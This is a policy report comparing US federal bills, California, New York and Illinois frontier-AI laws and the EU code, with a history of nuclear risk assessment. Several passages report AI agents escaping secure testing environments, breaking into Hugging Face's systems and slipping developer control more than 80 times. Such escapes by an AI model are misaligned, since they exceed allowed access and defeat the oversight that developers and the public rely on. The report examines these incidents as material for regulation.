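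Some of the most useful work is criticism of other people's drafts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its reviewers objected that the most important requirements depend on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". They thought the blueprint compressed several years of work into single sentences. They worried most that a federal law could override state rules before the evaluations meant to replace them were working.

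Other think tanks mainly want to limit what a law can do. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded to a Senate proposal. He accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork of rules for other digital technologies had proved costly and confusing. This is almost the opposite of what the coalition asked for three weeks earlier, so both sides could support a federal framework in principle and still oppose each other's version.

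### People who change jobs

Ideas also travel when the people who hold them change employer. Carnegie's November report lists eighteen writers and advisers, and discloses that six of them had moved by the time it came out:

| Person | Organisation during the work | Organisation in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
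| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Chen moved from a group that advised on handling incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports under SB 53. Ball had also worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025.

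Cuéllar helped to lead the commission behind California's approach, contributed to advice on carrying it out, and then joined a company that the state's law regulates. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote about if-then commitments for Carnegie, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Neither career is evidence of wrongdoing. Very few people understand both frontier models and regulation, and they are useful to every organisation in the field. But writers who may later want a job at a company or a funder have a reason to avoid offending it, and disclosure after the move does not tell readers whether this affected their earlier work.

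### Federal proposals in 2026

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four proposals show how differently policymakers in Washington were using the same ideas.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would require large developers to write frameworks covering the security of model weights, safety incidents and risks from internal use. Developers would also have to hire an Independent Verification Organization, a private body licensed through NIST's AI centre, to check twice a year whether they were complying and whether their frameworks were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call (2026).

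The idea of licensed private verifiers is older than the draft. In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which companies would buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The nonprofit Fathom has since promoted a similar scheme to legislators.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, turns these ideas into a much more detailed bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. It would also have to publish a justification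 within 30 days after making a material change to the framework.

The licensed verifiers would review only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate, which goes well beyond the procedural reviews that Anthropic once promised. If models that a verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

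The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is its definition of "adequate". Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $300 billion a year and carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the model passes. Yet a 1% yearly chance is a hundred times American nuclear regulators' target frequency for core damage, which is usually a far smaller disaster.

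Another clause would let officials raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power than the bill specifies, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a different approach on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists her six principles: enforceable federal standards; continuous testing and audits; disclosure and accountability; public-private partnerships; protections for children and workers, with human oversight of important decisions; and international cooperation led by the United States. NIST would write the standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent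 audit had confirmed that it met them.

Cantwell went further than the bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year, under which NIST's AI centre would develop voluntary testing standards (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her new list of dangers includes AI agents that escape secure testing environments, as OpenAI's model did in July. The objection to OpenAI's blueprint also applies here. If nobody may release a model without passing an audit, and NIST needs years to write the standard, the law has to specify what happens in the meantime. The penalties are also undecided.

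*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) appeared in November and borrows from outside the AI field. It reads like a politician's policy summary, but the text identifies no politician, author, office or organisation. Anyone who cites it should describe it as unsigned, because readers cannot check the interests behind it.

Its main proposal is a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks, and companies that knowingly hid serious ones could face civil liability.

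The nuclear comparison helps explain the scale's appeal and its main difficulty. The Department of Energy sorts a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm from an accident could spread. A facility goes in Category 1 if an accident there could seriously affect people beyond the site, and in Category 3 if it could cause only local harm. Officials have no quantity like the amount of radioactive material to measure in a model, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial left even one biological threshold unresolved. Six months would probably be enough to publish a scale, but not to find out whether it put models in the right categories.

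| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's principles | Unsigned framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules | Developers, in their frameworks | Developers, above a federal minimum | NIST | NIST with nuclear, defence, intelligence and health agencies |
| Who checks | Licensed private verifiers | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Government and independent experts | Federal examiners inside the companies |
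| Main borrowing | Company frameworks and licensed verifiers | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Federal technical standards and audits | Nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels |
| Stage reached | Discussion draft | Bill introduced in the House | No legislative text | No legislative text |

The Hugging Face breach prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to push in August for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

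Meanwhile, senators were privately negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it within a week. John Thune, the Republican leader, and Ted Cruz were working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, people close to the talks considered it the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before November's elections. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that one option was a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A month later, Thune was still working on a bill, and Cantwell had no part in the talks.

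In 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators spent several months turning their own framework on extreme AI risks into a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office. They introduced the bill in December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Unfinished bills in the present Congress will lapse in the same way when it ends on 3 January 2027.

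### Expertise or private influence

People comfortable with these routes see them as the ordinary way technical knowledge enters law. Somebody has to explain to legislators what model weights are and why someone would steal them, and the people who know have mostly worked at a developer, an evaluator or a research institute. Repeated wording can also be useful. If California and Congress define catastrophic risk the same way, a developer can prepare one set of documents for both, and courts can learn from each other's decisions.

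Critics think companies and a small group of donors set the terms before public debate begins. The evidence for this is strongest on the basic form of regulation. Developers wrote their own frameworks first, and most early legislative proposals then required them to keep doing so. By the time Cantwell and the coalition asked for government-written standards, they were arguing against an established model in which developers wrote their own.

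The donors are also few and very large. Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and Politico reported that year that Open Philanthropy's money had helped pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the September letter, got most of its wealth from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also come under attack for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported AI safety work. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers report their sources of funding, but it requires them to be independent only from the AI industry, so a verifier that relied on a single philanthropist could still qualify.

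The companies and the donor-funded groups disagree, though, about who should write the standards and whether states may go further, which are probably the two most important questions in any federal bill. Relations can also be hostile. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode during its legal fight with Elon Musk, partly to find out whether Musk was funding the group. Encode denied that he was and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

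Opponents of regulation are also well funded. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI safety bill and later signed the September letter. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. The White House has preferred voluntary standards and self-regulation, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that investors and founders at a San Francisco technology conference that October were delighted by this approach. Their ideal federal framework would override state laws and replace them with very few requirements.

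## What laws have taken from the frameworks

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union brought its own rules into force. All four borrowed the companies' central idea, a written safety framework that the developer must follow. Legislators have been much less willing to give anyone other than the developer the power to judge whether the framework is good enough or to stop a dangerous model. Several bills included such powers at first but lost them before becoming law.

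### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener took through the California legislature in 2024, would have turned the strictest promises in company frameworks into legal duties. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, if that computing power cost over $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the weights, and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. Company frameworks contain the same if-then commitment, but the state's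 attorney general could have enforced this one.

Other parts of the bill went beyond what any company had promised. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

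*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It reports that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. The EU's negotiators never seriously considered a shutdown requirement or rules for computing providers.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in a state bill, which was unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

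That is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same threshold and exempts developers with modest revenue from most of its duties, so it focuses even more on the largest companies. SB 53 and the vetoed bill differ far more in what they require developers to do.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

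A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe:

- the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, which may be arranged in tiers
- its safeguards, and how it decides whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside evaluators, if any
- its protection of unreleased weights
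- its plans for responding to incidents, and its internal governance
- the risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Nearly everything on this list also appears in company frameworks. The developer must review its framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal.

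The definition of catastrophic risk determines how much these provisions cover. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

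These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a model helped criminals steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms, the total loss would be $2 billion, but it would come from thousands of separate incidents, and people would be directing the attacks. A developer could leave this danger out of its framework without breaking the law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

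The bill lost several stronger provisions before it passed. In July 2025, Wiener added a duty to hire independent evaluators, but the legislature removed it before the final vote. The law only requires developers to disclose whether they use such evaluators. According to an early California Assembly analysis, the bill's whistleblower protections at first covered contractors as well as employees, and the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law has neither provision. Instead, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

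*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A small change in wording narrowed the whistleblower clause, which now protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal acts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints about both the narrower eligibility and the weaker safeguards.

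### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed even more. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law applies from January 2027.

| | Earlier versions of RAISE | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and of some cheaper copies | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more than $500 million in revenue |
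| Harm that counts | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Not a separate risk | Included |
| A model that poses an unreasonable risk | The developer may not deploy it | No ban |
| Outside evaluation | Required | The developer discloses whether it uses any |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
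| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The "cheaper copies" were distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. CSIS suggests that legislators added them because of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was reportedly very cheap to train. Legislators probably dropped the clause because another technique could produce an equally powerful small model that the law would not cover.

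The amendments widened the range of dangers that a framework must address by lowering the casualty threshold and adding loss of control. But they also removed the ban on deployment and the outside evaluation, the two provisions that would have let someone overrule a developer's judgement.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the same reporting deadlines as SB 53. But it also requires an independent audit of each covered developer's safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The bill had broad support in the legislature, which suggests that mandatory audits were politically possible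 by 2026.

The Illinois auditors must write a report identifying any failure to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that the penalties could discourage the independent researchers, many of them in small groups, who do much of this work. The concern is reasonable, although auditors in other industries accept legal liability and charge for it. A more serious limit is that if a framework is weak, an auditor checking compliance can only confirm that the developer is doing the little it promised.

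Michigan is considering a bill that would require audits, while a Massachusetts bill closely resembles SB 53. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the independent verification scheme that also appears in federal proposals.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are certainly incomplete, since developers now rarely disclose how much computing power they use, but they give an idea of how many more models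 the European rules cover.

The Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only briefly, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter follows the structure of a company framework very closely. A developer that signs the code agrees to write a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, apply safeguards, and report to the AI Office on each model.

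The code is stricter about risk tiers than the American laws are. Signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and must leave a safety margin. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its policy in March 2025. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until they become acceptable, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

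Outside evaluation is required unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Industry representatives complained that this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the rules on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". Developers could use the second exception as an excuse, because qualified evaluators are scarce and developers have some influence over how many there are.

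Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the kind of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The list includes serious breaches in which nobody is hurt, which SB 53 does not.

Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it complies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to do the same for its remaining duties. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have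 a track record. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which elements survived

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed |
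| Risk tiers | Not required | Thresholds required, tiers optional | As in SB 53 after amendment | As in SB 53 | Required |
| Third-party evaluation | Yearly audit | Added in July 2025, then removed | In an early version, then removed | Yearly audit | Required, with two exceptions |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No general duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, but narrowed | In an early version, then removed | Yes | Basic, alongside separate EU law |
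| Ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risk | Yes | No | In an early version, then removed | No | Yes, by criteria the developer sets |

Only the European rules require a developer's safeguards to be adequate. SB 1047 would have required this too, but it never became law. Under the European code, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them. The three American laws require developers to disclose their safeguards and follow them, and Illinois also requires an outside check on whether they did.

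These laws do slightly more than require disclosure. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 and then ignores it can be fined, which was not true of a voluntary framework. But the law also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises to block 95% of jailbreak attempts breaks the law if it blocks 90% and carries on regardless, while it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A developer can also replace a demanding promise with an easier one if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

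### NIST's framework and China's

Some laws refer to an existing framework by name instead of copying parts of it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerned discrimination by systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required companies using such systems to have a risk-management programme, and named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether it was reasonable. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing it followed one of these frameworks.

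Colorado postponed the start of the law from February to 30 June 2026, and legislators then moved to replace it with a narrower one. A company should therefore check the current statute before relying on this defence.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A company that finds a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

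These clauses give companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary framework without requiring them to. They also let NIST change what counts as a defence in Texas by revising its text, without a vote in the Texas legislature. Neither statute has much bearing on catastrophic risk. SB 53 is less specific about standards. Developers must explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but they can choose which ones.

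China has a national framework but has not made it binding. A standards committee under the country's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It suggests grading risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. These criteria are closer to those in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework than to the capability thresholds of American companies.

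China's binding rules for AI developers mostly cover the content that AI produces, the labelling of that content, and the registration of services open to the public. A developer there may need official approval to launch a chatbot, but following the guidance on catastrophic risk is still voluntary. In the American states with frontier laws, developers generally have binding duties on catastrophic risk but don't need approval to launch a chatbot.

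### The argument over disclosure

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against copying California's law nationally. ARI, which later signed the September coalition letter, wants a federal law to require adequate safeguards and stop developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, so that there is some recourse against a company that fails to protect the public. It also wants agencies to be able to set formal standards that draw on companies' best existing practices.

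ARI's other objection is that a federal law designed like SB 53 could leave outdated definitions in force for years. SB 53 depends on the legislature to revise its definitions, which is tolerable in a state that passes hundreds of bills a year, but Congress acts much less often.

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this decision, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons.

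Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon be outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Singer, Ziosi and their Carnegie co-writers defend SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a way to gather the evidence California will need for better rules. They accept that the state still needs stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports.

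A duty to take reasonable care doesn't need a technical standard, though the defenders are right that nobody in 2025 could have written a good one for, say, jailbreak resistance. Courts apply that duty to doctors and engineers by asking what a competent professional would have done, and the answer changes as the profession learns. The evidence-gathering argument is stronger, but it holds only if the law actually brings in the evidence.

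### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first serious test of its reporting rules came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that California concluded the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that these did not trigger the law either.

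The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

| What counts under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
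| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable, since it happened during a cybersecurity test |

The definition therefore mostly covers incidents that have already caused casualties. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common and reveal the same faults. SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence, so leaving out most near misses is a serious flaw.

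Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, and he is probably right about this. The bill defined an incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as one way this could happen. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed, by covering models during training and testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But Constantin reports that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that took over a stranger's servers just to use their computing power might not count. An attack on the developer's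 own systems would not count either, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

The public also cannot see what developers have reported, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received.

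California is already revising its approach. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. On 18 September, Newsom also ordered state agencies to work with outside experts on new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

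The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

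The proposed shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model but would not have let an official simply order a shutdown. In June, CSIS concluded that shutdown duties had lost support. Escapes by AI agents over the summer restored that support within five months, at least in the governor's office. The recommendations still need legislation. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

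### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before the recommendations came out, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and the company's wider safety practices. The legal grounds in the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's law on public nuisance. Both laws are much older than the frontier AI industry, and the caption does not list SB 53.

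SB 53 could still be relevant, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If one of those policies was in the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, ignoring it could also violate that law. In the complaint's introduction, however, Bonta uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI misled the public when it promised secure test environments and robust monitoring.

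The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Neither depends on whether a model has been released or anyone has died, and a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. But the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. Courts can also count violations in ways that produce much larger penalties. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh, they counted each misleading communication separately, and the penalty came to about $302 million.

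Bonta's figures also show that the state gets little information through SB 53's reporting rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state learned the larger number through an investigation that included a subpoena, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

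An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the breach (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Whatever the outcome, developers now have a reason to be careful about what they promise in public, including in documents that no AI law requires. If a framework claims that the company constantly monitors its models, a prosecutor can compare that claim with the company's records and allege fraud if the two don't match.

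## How risk assessment entered law in nuclear power, offshore oil and banking

SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic published the first company framework. Governments also wrote structured risk methods into the rules for nuclear power, offshore oil and banking, and have had decades to see how well this worked. These cases show what pushed lawmakers to act and what happened when firms assessed their own risks. They can't show how often such methods fail to become law, because the methods became law in all three.

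### A discredited nuclear study, then an accident

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be, but no serious estimate of how likely one was. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the likelihood could be calculated.

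An update in 1965 projected worse accidents because reactors had grown. To put this in context, the AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of an accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC did not believe this. The contractor had no good way to account for failures with a common cause, such as two backup pumps failing because the same technician had maintained both badly. The AEC did not publish the update.

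In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who had become a critic of the AEC, asked to see it. The AEC refused, but promised a new study. To give the work some independence, it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead more than 50 contractors and AEC staff. The method, which used fault trees from the aerospace industry, came from a government agency rather than the companies that ran reactors, but that agency badly wanted a reassuring answer.

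The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. It traced the sequences of failures that could damage the core at two reactors and estimated the probability of each. By then Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because its duties conflicted, and had given regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The AEC's own regulatory staff had already reviewed the study. Muntzing's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* reported that some of the consequence calculations were optimistic, but that the staff substantially agreed the risk was very low. After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a panel of seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis. In September 1978 the panel praised the study's method but criticised how confidently it had presented its results.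 The panel found that the study had underestimated its own uncertainty, dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and assumed unrealistically smooth evacuations. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and called the original peer review inadequate.

About two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators shut off pumps that the core needed. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks like this one mattered more than the large pipe breaks engineers had mainly worried about. It had also predicted that the plant would contain a badly damaged core, which the plant mostly did. It had not predicted that operators would turn off the pumps because of a misleading instrument,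 and it had examined a different make of reactor.

This partial success was enough to restore the study's reputation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that this outcome makes the method's rise look inevitable, even though the AEC had struggled to decide whether to attempt the study.

Even after the accident, the method entered regulation slowly. The NRC adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1989 it began to require a probabilistic assessment for new standard reactor designs. In 1995 it decided to use such assessments more widely, and in 1998 it explained how the owner of an existing plant could use one to support a change to the plant's licence.

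The nuclear industry also used risk assessment to try to head off new rules on severe accidents. A study it began for this purpose in 1981 had concluded by 1984 that such accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had found. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later objected that plants' risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed. If so, the assessments underestimated the same kind of error that WASH-1400 had missed and that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

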